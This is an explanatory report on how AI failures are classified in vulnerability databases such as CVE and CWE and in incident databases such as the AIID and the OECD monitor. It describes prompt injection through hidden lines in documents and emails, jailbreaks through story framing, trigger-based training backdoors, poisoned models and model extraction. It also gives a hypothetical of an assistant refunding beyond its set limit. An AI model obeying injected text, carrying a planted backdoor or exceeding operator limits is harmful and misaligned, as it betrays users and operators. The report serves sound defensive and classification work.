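# How AI failures are categorised in vulnerability and incident databases

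## What vulnerability records and incident records are

A vulnerability database is a public record of defects in particular products that an attacker could use to break their security. Security teams use it to decide what to repair. An artificial intelligence (AI) incident database is a public record of events in which an AI system played a part in harm, such as a driverless car killing a pedestrian or a face-recognition match leading to a wrongful arrest. Researchers, companies and policymakers consult it to learn what AI systems have done in use.

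Vulnerability records are an older practice than AI incident records. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a large public collection of reported AI harms, opened only in 2020. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes how its editors work, and names cybersecurity as perhaps the most relevant field with an established way of reporting incidents.

Failures in AI products are often hard to classify as vulnerabilities or incidents. When a chatbot leaks a customer's data, the cause may be a bug in ordinary code, manipulation by an outsider, or the model failing to follow its instructions without any provocation. Someone has to decide whether to record a vulnerability, an incident, both or neither.

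### Five terms and one example

Suppose an online shop buys an AI customer-service assistant from a software company. The assistant can change the email address on a customer's account, but it never checks that the person asking owns the account.

A **weakness** is a general type of mistake. Here the mistake is letting people act on an account without checking that they are allowed to, and any program that handles accounts could contain it. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains several security catalogues, publishes a numbered list of weakness types called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in software, hardware or a service that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities".

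A **vulnerability** is a flaw in a particular product that someone can exploit to break its security. In the example, it is the missing check in version 2.1 of the company's assistant. *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, uses cross-site scripting, a common mistake in websites, to show the difference between a type of flaw and a vulnerability. The type is numbered CWE-79, while a publicly known case of it in one product would receive an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the international scheme for numbering publicly disclosed vulnerabilities.

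Under the formal definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a product has a vulnerability when it contains at least one weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can see the data), integrity (whether the data stay correct) or availability (whether the system keeps working). The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". MITRE's glossary defines a security policy as the set of behaviours that are valid for a product, and describes it as generally implicit, based on the code or the programmer's assumptions. This leaves much room for argument about AI systems. Nobody may have written down which requests the shop's assistant should refuse, so two engineers can read the same chat and disagree about whether the assistant broke any policy.

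An **exploit** is a working method for using a vulnerability. The attacker opens a chat, gives a victim's name, says that the old email address no longer works and asks the assistant to switch the account to a new one. The attacker then has a password reset sent to the new address and uses it to take over the account.

An **incident** is something that happened. For example, somebody uses the exploit one night on forty accounts and orders goods with the customers' saved cards. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harms it lists are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain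 legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The thefts would count as harm to property.

A **hazard** is a danger that has not yet caused harm. For example, there is a hazard if a researcher has published the exploit and two hundred shops still run version 2.1, but no theft has taken place. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The AIID has a similar category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or has yet to be detected.

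Databases draw the line between incidents and hazards differently, mainly because they treat near misses differently. Suppose the attacker persuades the assistant to change an address, but a shop employee cancels the request before it takes effect. The AIID would count this as an incident because its definition covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*), and a near harm is one that something outside the system prevented. The OECD would classify it as a hazard because no harm followed. If the assistant's own fraud check had stopped the change, the AIID would usually not count it even as a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked.

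There is no agreed standard for such cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that there was no consensus on the term as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions still differed. Most of those written for policy, including the OECD's, require actual harm, while broader ones also include events that could have caused harm. Two databases can therefore report different numbers of incidents from the same facts.

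### Defect records and event records

A vulnerability record describes a defect in a product. Under the CVE Program's rules, it must list at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to a public reference. It does not have to identify a victim or a date of harm. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, says the program's primary purpose is to identify each vulnerability uniquely and link it to specific versions of code. A record for the shop's assistant would list the software company, version 2.1 and the missing check. The version that fixed the defect would be added later.

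An incident record describes an event and its harm. The AIID's entry for the thefts would give the date, the shop as deployer (whoever put the system to use), the software company as developer, the customers as the harmed parties, and the assistant as the implicated system. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the database's definition "eventy", meaning that a risk has to come true before it qualifies. The paper uses the word to explain why, two years after launch, submissions that described risks without a qualifying event had piled up in the review queue.

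The two kinds of record are also counted differently. Organisations that assign CVE identifiers normally give two problems separate identifiers if a developer could fix them independently. The missing check is one vulnerability, however many shops run the software. AIID editors count events, so thefts at three unconnected shops could become three incidents. They normally add a second news story, or a lawsuit a year later, to the existing incident record as a further report. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 count of 5,499 reports for 1,366 distinct incidents, or about four reports each.

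Neither kind of record can replace the other. Many vulnerabilities never hurt anyone, and an incident may involve no vulnerability. For example, a fraudster who clones a voice to trick a grandmother out of her savings causes an AI incident even if the voice tool worked as its maker intended. When a developer fixes a vulnerability in a new version of a product, the CVE record can point readers to that version. The fix doesn't undo any harm that has already happened, so editors can only update the incident record with what people did afterwards, such as an investigation or compensation.

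Some collections blur the boundary. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance develops, uses "vulnerability" for problems of ethics and performance as well as security. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an AVID report on a sentiment-rating model that gave biased scores to a neutral phrase about the country where a film was shot. The case involves no attacker or security failure, so it fits better under "flaw", a wider term that some AI researchers prefer for any reportable defect or unwanted behaviour.

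### Backdoors, telemetry and misbehaviour

Disputes about AI products often turn on three further words, which people sometimes apply to the same piece of software.

In ordinary security usage, a **backdoor** is a hidden function that bypasses normal controls. For example, an engineer at a software company might write in a secret phrase that unlocks any customer's account. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that a trigger sets off. An attacker might add examples to an assistant's training data in which an account transfer always follows a certain odd phrase. The assistant would then behave normally until somebody typed the phrase. Investigators can find the engineer's secret phrase by reading the code, but the planted behaviour is stored in the model's numerical settings, so they have to look for it by other means,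 such as testing. Both kinds of backdoor give someone hidden access or control.

**Telemetry** is data that software sends its maker about how and where people use it. The assistant might report its version number, the shop's time zone and how long each chat lasted. Much of this is routine, and objections concern what the maker told its users and whether they agreed. MITRE's glossary defines a related term, "information exposure", as the intentional or unintentional disclosure of information to an actor who lacks explicit authorisation. Under that definition, whether telemetry counts as an exposure or a normal feature could depend on the contract.

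**Misbehaviour** occurs when an AI system acts against its instructions or its developer's intentions. It does not require an outside attacker. For example, the shop might tell the assistant to refund no more than £50, but the assistant refunds £400 because a customer sounded upset. An investigator judges this by comparing what the system did with what its operators had told it to do. If the customer had instead sent a document with a hidden line ordering a £400 refund, and the assistant had obeyed it, the cause would be **prompt injection**, in which an AI system treats text placed in material it reads as an instruction and follows it. The shop loses the same amount in both cases, but the second involves an attacker and a route of attack.

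These differences affect which database can take a case. The CVE Program's rules allow but do not require a vulnerability record for a product that someone has made malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor. Undisclosed telemetry has no obvious place in an incident database unless somebody can point to harm. Misbehaviour fits an incident database well once it leads to harm, but it fits a vulnerability database badly until someone can say what an attacker would exploit. People can also disagree about what to call a single feature. In July 2026, a Chinese state database described a hidden marker in Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, as a backdoor, while Anthropic called it a measure against abuse.

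### The main databases

Most Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records come from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign identifiers within a stated scope. Many CNAs are vendors that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, then takes in every CVE record and adds detail to some of them. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on human editors, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) sorts news coverage largely by machine.

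| Database | Who runs it | What one record stands for | Who may submit | Who assigns the category | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List | MITRE, with US government sponsorship | One vulnerability in one or more named products | Anyone may request an identifier; CNAs publish the records | The CNA, often the vendor | Giving everyone the same name for a flaw |
| CWE | MITRE | One type of weakness | The security community contributes | MITRE's CWE team maintains the entries | Stating the type or cause of a vulnerability |
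| NVD | NIST | One CVE record, sometimes with added detail | No separate route; records come from CVE | NIST analysts, for priority records | Deciding which flaws to fix first |
| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | One flaw in an AI model, dataset or system | Outside contributors | Labels follow AVID's own taxonomy | Auditing and developing AI systems |
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | One harmful or nearly harmful event | Anyone | Human editors | Learning from past failures |
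| AIM | OECD | One event in the news | News feed only, as of September 2025 | Language models | Evidence for AI policy |

China's industry ministry runs a vulnerability platform that is also called the "National Vulnerability Database" in English. Its abbreviation, NVDB, distinguishes it from the American NVD.

The CVE List's programme has its secretariat at MITRE, according to MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program*, and is sponsored by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These arrangements may soon change. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new CISA framework for the programme. Members of the public can get an identifier without belonging to a CNA. MITRE is the CNA of last resort, typically where a product's vendor has no CNA of its own, and it asks requesters to identify what the flaw affects, categorise it and state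 in good faith that it is new and valid. The first label on such a flaw may therefore come from the person who found it.

The NVD used to aim to add severity scores and product lists to every CVE record, but it could not keep up with submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would add detail only to records that met its priority criteria. It also stopped routinely issuing its own severity score where the CNA had already supplied one. For many flaws, the only rating in the record is now the vendor's rating of its own product, unless a user asks NIST for another.

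The AI Incident Database (AIID) invites people to submit events even if they doubt that the events qualify, and its editors sort the submissions afterwards. The AIM instead uses language models to label each AI-related event in a feed of news articles as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, so it cannot record an event that no outlet in the feed covers.

### Three decisions about every case

Any of these databases has to decide whether to admit a case, what type to give it and how to describe it.

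The first step is deciding whether to admit a case, and a refusal can end the process. If the company behind the shop's assistant is a CNA, it normally gets to decide first whether the missing check is a vulnerability. It might reply that each shop was supposed to switch on identity checks itself, though the requester could dispute this. AIID editors would start from the thefts. Atherton and McGregor ask them whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The vendor and the editors could reach opposite answers without either being wrong, because the vendor is judging the product and the editors are judging what happened to the customers.

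The type recorded for the shop's case could be a missing permission check or manipulation of a language model, and both would be accurate. An engineer who reads "missing permission check" will probably add ordinary code that verifies the customer before any change goes through. One who reads "manipulation" may instead train the model to refuse suspicious requests, which still leaves the account function open to anyone who finds wording the model accepts.

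The description is the part of a record that most later readers will see. In the CVE List, it may be brief and formulaic; the CVE Program allows software to generate it from the record's other fields and regards the prose as less and less important. In the AIID, it is usually a paragraph of about 500 characters. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" while a claim rests on a news story or a pending lawsuit, and state a violation directly once a court or regulator has formally found one. They record public allegations without ruling on every factual claim in them. In an entry on the forty stolen accounts, they could write that the assistant reportedly let an attacker change the customers' email addresses, but not that the software company had been negligent.

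## How the CVE Program decides whether an AI flaw counts

The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope covers a product, often the vendor, usually decides whether a flaw enters the CVE List. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025), which guide this decision, use "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for matters left to the CNA. Most of the tests for a vulnerability are recommendations, so two CNAs can follow the rules and still disagree about the same AI flaw.

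### From report to record

In the earlier example, the shop assistant changes a customer's email address without checking who is asking. A researcher notices the missing check and wants a CVE record for it.

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, here the software company if it is a CNA.
2. The CNA decides whether the report describes a vulnerability. It should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of one, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product is within its scope.
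3. The CNA decides how many vulnerabilities there are. If it can't tell whether a developer could fix two problems independently, it should treat them as one.
4. The CNA writes the record and publishes it. It should do so within 24 hours of making the identifier public, and must do so within 72 hours.

Each CNA answers to a Root, an organisation that approves the scopes of a group of CNAs and reviews serious or repeated failures to follow the rules. The CVE Board approves the rules and can revoke a CNA's status. MITRE, the programme's secretariat, is also a top-level Root.

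If the flaw is already public, the CNA has 72 hours to respond. If the CNA declines or stays silent, the Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The Root must also step in where a vendor has documented in advance that it will not assign an identifier.

If the flaw is still secret, a researcher whom a vendor has turned down must use the CVE Program's dispute procedure. The operational rules set no deadline for that procedure, so the researcher has some incentive to publish the flaw.

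### The tests for a vulnerability

The programme's determination rules narrow its broad definition of a vulnerability. A CNA should not treat a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. Security impact includes giving an attacker more access, making the target less available, or breaching security policy in some other way.

An insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the settings should not. A vendor that ships the assistant with its identity checks off therefore has a weaker argument that each shop should have switched them on.

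No CVE rule exempts intended features, so a CNA cannot refuse a record merely because a product works as designed. It still has to decide whether the design lets somebody do what a security policy forbids. The CVE Program expects the CNA to use its own judgement when that policy is implicit.

Two rules deal with malicious code. One lets a CNA record a product that someone has modified to become malicious. The other bans CNAs from assigning identifiers to general-purpose code that is deliberately malicious, such as a virus. The 2024 version of the rules used the same wording. A hidden function that a vendor deliberately builds into its own product fits neither rule well, because it isn't a general-purpose virus and no outsider has modified the product. The CNA would have to apply the ordinary test of security impact instead, and the CNA may well be the vendor that built the function.

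The only rule that mentions AI by name is that a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, so a vendor can't refuse a record just because the product is a language model. If a CNA cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning an identifier, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue under a common name.

### Five AI failures under the rules

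Unsafe model loading is the easiest case because it plainly has a security impact. Some models come as pickle files, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. A program that opens such a file carelessly will run any code an attacker has put in it, which may give the attacker control of the computer. The CNA also has to work out which product is at fault. Each program that uses the format insecurely gets its own identifier, unless developers have no secure way to use the format, in which case a single identifier covers the problem.

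Whether a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability depends on what the attacker gains. Suppose an assistant that reads its owner's email receives a message with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the assistant follows it, the attack crosses a security boundary, and the harm to confidentiality is the same as in an ordinary break-in. If the same technique only makes the assistant write its summaries in rhyme, the attack crosses no such boundary, and the CNA could reasonably find no security impact and refuse a record.

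In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to bypass its restrictions, for example by asking for forbidden instructions as part of a story. This doesn't necessarily give the user access to anyone else's data or account. Under another rule, CNAs should not treat evading detection as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. A chatbot that its maker advertises as "safe" would probably not meet that condition, but a filter that its maker says will block credit-card numbers might, if a user could get the numbers past it by spelling them out. Whether a jailbreak counts can also depend on the model's tools. A customer who jailbreaks an assistant with access to a shop's accounts may obtain other people's orders, which is a clear security impact.

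A poisoned model could qualify under the rule on modified products. For example, an attacker might break into a medical company's account on a model-sharing site and replace its scan-reading model with one that misses tumours whenever a small mark appears in the corner of the image. A CNA may assign this an identifier but doesn't have to. If the attacker had instead uploaded a harmful model under a new name, it would look more like deliberately malicious code, which must not receive an identifier. Cases where a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned web pages are harder to classify, because nobody tampered with the finished product.

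Memorised training data is perhaps the hardest of the five. A language model may repeat a stranger's phone number from its training data. Someone who deliberately extracts the number has learned private information, which arguably harms confidentiality. But large models commonly memorise some of their data, and the CNA would have to decide what security policy this breaks. A developer has set an explicit policy if it promised customers that their documents would never appear in anyone else's answers, but may not have set one if it trained on public web pages and promised nothing.

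The programme has tried to give CNAs firmer guidance on such cases. Its AI Working Group has existed since August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October record that the group had drafted a playbook for organisations releasing AI products, meant to clarify when a flaw should get a CVE identifier. The playbook concentrated on model-loading bugs and prompt injection. Board members discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, and saw a need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities apart from weaknesses and exploits.

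It is unclear whether the playbook came out. It does not appear in the notes from an online forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, though that forum was about using AI to find flaws rather than flaws in AI. If it did not come out, CNAs have only the general rules to follow.

### Should a model have its own CVE?

The Working Group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for this view. It describes a model as a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it. That software may be a framework, which is a library for running models, or an application such as a chatbot. The software is also where developers can apply a patch.

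NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before giving a model an identifier. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack.

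NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses carefully written queries to extract secret data from a database one bit at a time. The database answers every query correctly, and the fault lies in the application that passed on the queries without cleaning them. Likewise, if a competitor copies a model by sending it millions of questions, NVIDIA would blame the service that set no limit on questions or revealed too much in its answers. The company treats jailbreaks and memorised data similarly, and asks application developers to detect or restrict the queries.

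NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training. An identifier could be useful here because a poisoned file is a distinct object that a security team can look for on its servers and delete. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and models come from will often work better.

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as requiring a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a breach of a policy that may be implicit. NVIDIA paraphrases CVE policy as requiring the violation of a "guarantee" of one of those properties, but the definition doesn't use that word. A model can therefore meet the definition even when it does exactly what its training prepared it to do.

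The programme has also given identifiers to problems that affect a whole class of products. Its rules cite CVE-2004-2761 as an example of how advances in computing power can make an existing cryptographic algorithm insecure. The algorithm worked as its designers intended, and every product that relied on it was affected. If an ageing algorithm can have an identifier, a weakness common to many models arguably could too. NVIDIA could still answer that users were able to replace the algorithm, whereas they cannot replace a language model with one that is immune to jailbreaks.

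Who can fix a flaw also matters. One remedy NVIDIA suggests for memorised data is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the result. Developers usually apply it during training, and an application developer who downloads the finished weights cannot add it to that training. If only the model's developer can supply a safer version, users need to know the model's name and version number.

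Zafran makes the more practical objection that missing identifiers slow down fixes. When researchers each describe a data-poisoning method differently, defenders find it harder to write detection rules or set repair deadlines. This is a reason to have a shared name, though not necessarily a CVE.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes another view, that the mechanism of a failure matters less than whether it violates a security property. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model, so prompt injection can't be dismissed as normal model behaviour. The view doesn't determine whether the record should name the model or the application around it.

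NVIDIA's rule works well where an application developer can fix the problem, as with the email assistant, whose developer could make it ask its owner before forwarding anything. It works less well when the flaw is in the weights of a downloadable model that thousands of organisations run in different applications, and the model's developer could release a corrected version. Separate records for each application would then hide the common cause.

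### What gets recorded and what vendors accept

Records of ordinary software flaws in AI products are more common than records of attacks on the AI itself. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) classified about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 using several AI agents in an "actor-critic" design, in which one part proposes a label and another checks it. The system sorted each record into one of three groups: unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI". It then matched the adversarial cases to NIST's list of attacks on machine learning.

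About 1.57% of the records were relevant to AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records and adversarial AI made up 0.52%, so roughly two in three AI-related records described a conventional flaw in AI software. Maugeri also found that records with adversarial implications were rare until 2024, and that some of NIST's attack categories were under-represented.

These figures fit the claim that most AI flaws are in the surrounding software, but they can't prove it. If CNAs reject reports about models, those reports never become CVEs, and a study of this kind would miss them. Short descriptions may also leave out the AI component. Maugeri recommends adding full security advisories and using more advanced language models in future work.

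Piao and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when a researcher tries to report a flaw to the vendor. They took 264 companies from the market-research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories and searched for each company's policy on vulnerability reports. Ninety-six companies (36%) had no reporting channel, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The team divided the relevant text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and labelled each one. Two members independently labelled a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 would be perfect agreement).

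Policies most often covered flaws that resembled traditional security problems. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model, was in scope 90% of the time, and prompt injection 71%. Jailbreaking was in scope only 27% of the time, and hallucination, where a model states something false, 17%. These percentages apply only to the minority of vendors that discuss AI.

The researchers also sorted all 264 companies by approach. They called 46 "proactive" because they explained which AI reports they would take, 115 "silent" because their policies did not mention AI reports, and the other 103 "restrictive". Nearly all of the restrictive group were probably the 96 companies with no reporting channel, so a researcher who finds a flaw in one of their products is more likely to have nowhere to report it than to have a report considered and rejected.

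For comparison, Piao and colleagues took 1,130 events up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database and linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors. Most public incidents concerned unsafe content, while vendors and academic researchers paid more attention to technical attacks. So the most common kind of public incident is one that vendors seldom accept as a vulnerability. Part of the gap may arise because the database draws on news reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a chatbot's shocking answer than about a stolen model.

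A vendor's disclosure policy is separate from CVE decisions. A vendor can pay a researcher for a report without ever requesting an identifier, and a Root may later consider a jailbreak a vulnerability even though the vendor's reward scheme excludes jailbreaks. But the policy affects which reports researchers submit, and therefore which flaws a CNA assesses.

### Why counts of "AI CVEs" differ

Counts of "AI CVEs" range from one to about two thousand, mainly because some people count flaws in AI products, as Maugeri did, while others count flaws that AI has found in ordinary software.

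Many counts of the second type concern Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use its Claude Mythos model to search for security flaws. The Register's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing CVE count is still guesswork* reported on an early search of the CVE database by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) gave a later figure in July. Anthropic (2026) publishes its own running total on a disclosure dashboard.

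| Count | What it includes | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CVEs tied directly to Project Glasswing | Before July 2026 | The Register |
| 40 | CVEs possibly linked to Anthropic's researchers | Before July 2026 | The Register |
| 126 | Published CVEs from Glasswing findings | Reported July 2026 | Callahan |
| About 670 | Flaws involving attacks on AI | 2021–2025 | Maugeri |
| 733 | CVEs and GitHub advisories for flaws that Claude found | To 2 November 2026 | Anthropic |
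| About 2,000 | All AI-related flaws, including ordinary bugs in AI software | 2021–2025 | Maugeri |

Maugeri's two totals here come from applying his percentages to 128,000 records. The single CVE tied to Glasswing in the early search was a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. It is an "AI CVE" only in that an AI model found it, so it is not evidence of how secure AI products are.

Timing accounts for some of the remaining differences. When Garrity searched, several well-known discoveries did not yet have identifiers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic's dashboard shows that its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Software maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some directly from Anthropic without outside review, and had patched 629 flaws. The number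 of identifiers therefore depends heavily on how fast people can check the findings. Anthropic's total of 733 also includes advisories from GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub numbers its advisories separately, and one flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub identifier.

The counting rules can also change the total. A CNA must not assign more than one identifier to a faulty library that fifty products share, but if fifty developers independently make the same mistake, each product should get its own. So fifty vulnerable AI assistants could appear as one CVE or as fifty. Some CNAs also put several distinct vulnerabilities under one identifier. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September, the Board planned to vote on making the recommendation against this practice a requirement. That would probably raise the counts without any product becoming less secure.

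Even the highest figure in the table is small compared with the whole list. The CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) report 46,959 new records in the preceding year. The list has since grown faster. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the Mythos announcement. This increase followed a drive to use AI to find flaws, so it doesn't show a sudden rise in flaws within AI systems.

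### AI companies as judges of their own products

*Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products* (Kapko, 2026) reported that there were more than 550 CNAs by October 2026. Flock, which sells number-plate readers and AI-powered cameras to police forces, had just become one. Zach Edwards, a security researcher, told Kapko that CNAs like Flock are "essentially grading their own homework".

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Kapko that vendors know their code, so they can confirm a flaw and link it to the affected versions and the fix, which an outsider may be unable to do. But she warned that the vendor also writes the description and often sets the severity score, and an inexperienced vendor may misjudge a flaw or play it down.

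In 2025, for example, researchers reported several defects in Flock's devices. The company submitted them to the US National Vulnerability Database but considered them immaterial because an attacker would need physical access. "These cameras sit on poles on public streets," Moussouris said. The CVE rules recommend leaving out most physical attacks, so a vendor could cite those rules in such a case. They make an exception if the product has a security feature or policy meant to resist the attack, and the vendor is again the first to decide whether the exception applies.

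AI companies now have the same power. According to Callahan, Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with authority over the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Readers can confirm the exact wording in the CVE Program's official list of partners, where the program must publish every CNA's approved scope. Under the scope Callahan describes, Anthropic would have the first opportunity to decide whether a flaw in Claude Code is a vulnerability. It is less clear how the scope applies to a model's behaviour. Anthropic could treat a model as part of a "service", or follow NVIDIA's reasoning and consider only the application.

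The rules limit a vendor's power in a few ways. When a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but there is no matching rule for when the supplier says it has none. If a vendor refuses once a flaw is public, the decision goes to the Root. These checks work only if someone outside the company knows about the flaw and is willing to pursue it. Enforcement has also been loose enough that, in September 2026, the Board set out to develop a formal escalation path for CNAs that break the rules, from a notice and retraining up to removal from the programme.

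AI companies also want to assign CVE identifiers to the flaws that their models find in other people's products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for this for an initial six months. Participants must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding, and check for duplicates. They must not assign an identifier if the vulnerable setup is unsupported or has no real importance for security.

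Before assigning an identifier, a participating AI company has to check whether someone else might be responsible for assigning it. If the product's supplier is a CNA, the AI company must leave the identifier to that supplier. If the product's security policy names some other CNA, the company must first try to work with that one. Otherwise, it must tell the supplier that it may use any CNA. If no other CNA has acted after 72 hours, the AI company can assign the identifier and publish the record itself.

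Under the ordinary 72-hour rule, a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists when a CNA fails to respond about a public flaw. Under the pilot, the company whose model found the flaw can make that decision itself if the supplier is not a CNA. The suppliers affected will often be small open-source projects. At the programme's July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said some suppliers were so overloaded that they might struggle to validate findings within the expected time.

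The pilot has some safeguards against hasty publication. Participants must notify suppliers before disclosing a flaw, follow a documented disclosure process for medium and high-severity flaws, and offer a fix where feasible. The 72-hour wait is a minimum, and a careful company could allow much longer.

Members of the CVE community have still raised concerns. At its 19 August meeting, the Board reaffirmed that the pilot operates within existing CNA rules, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). It also decided to convene a small group to review scope, duplicate findings and credit, and to recommend any changes needed.

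## How a weakness type is attached to an AI vulnerability

A CVE record usually identifies the type or cause of a vulnerability by a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). For the shop assistant that changes email addresses without checking who is asking, the natural choice is CWE-862, "Missing Authorization". "The way a security problem is described influences where attention goes," according to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*. CWE entries direct attention to the underlying mistake rather than to the attacker.

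### Levels, parents and mapping labels

CWE, launched in 2006, grew out of researchers' earlier work sorting more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 recurring types. The list has since grown to 956 weaknesses in version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). CISA sponsors CWE, and MITRE operates the institute that manages it.

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* describes four levels of detail:

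- A **pillar** is the most abstract kind of weakness. One example is Protection Mechanism Failure (CWE-693), which covers almost any missing or inadequate defence.
- A **class** is still very abstract, and typically applies to any programming language or technology. In Command Injection (CWE-77), for instance, outside input changes a command that a program sends to another component.
- A **base** has enough detail to suggest specific ways of finding and preventing the mistake. The entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, is a base.
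- A **variant** usually concerns one language or technology. In Eval Injection (CWE-95), a program takes text from outside and runs it as code.

Entries also have parents and children. CWE-1427 is a child of Command Injection because a prompt works like a command to the model. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can usually stop ordinary command injection by clearly marking which characters are data, whereas a language model receives both data and instructions as text and may follow either.

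Each CWE entry has a label showing whether vulnerabilities should be mapped to it. MITRE prefers mapping to base-level entries and marks CWE-1427 "Allowed". Some broader entries are "Allowed-with-Review", such as the class *Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm*, as republished by the vulnerability-numbering project GCVE. *Protection Mechanism Failure* is "Discouraged". MITRE prohibits mapping to its groupings, which it called categories until version 5.0, because they only help people browse the list.

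The organisations that write CVE records often ignore these labels. GCVE's *Protection Mechanism Failure* counts 1,370 vulnerabilities under that discouraged pillar. An engineer who reads such a record learns that some defence failed but not which one. MITRE staff have said that choosing overly broad or discouraged entries is a common mapping problem.

### How prompt injection became CWE-1427

Outside contributors wrote much of the entry on prompt injection. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the entry's history in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

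1. In March and August 2023, two contributors separately proposed entries on prompt injection through CWE's content development repository, where members of the public can suggest material.
2. On 21 June 2024, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the submission that became CWE-1427. The final entry also used parts of both earlier proposals.
3. CWE's Artificial Intelligence Working Group discussed the draft at several meetings. The history dates its feedback to 13 September 2024.
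4. MITRE released the entry in CWE version 4.16 on 19 November 2024.

The last three steps took about five months, but nearly 20 months passed between the first proposal and the release. During that time, anyone recording a prompt injection had to use a more general type. According to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*, people from the CWE and CVE communities set up the working group to find and fill such gaps.

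In CWE-1427, the mistake is that the product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. The entry lists "prompt injection" only as an alternative term, with a note that it refers to an attack and that other weaknesses can also make the attack possible.

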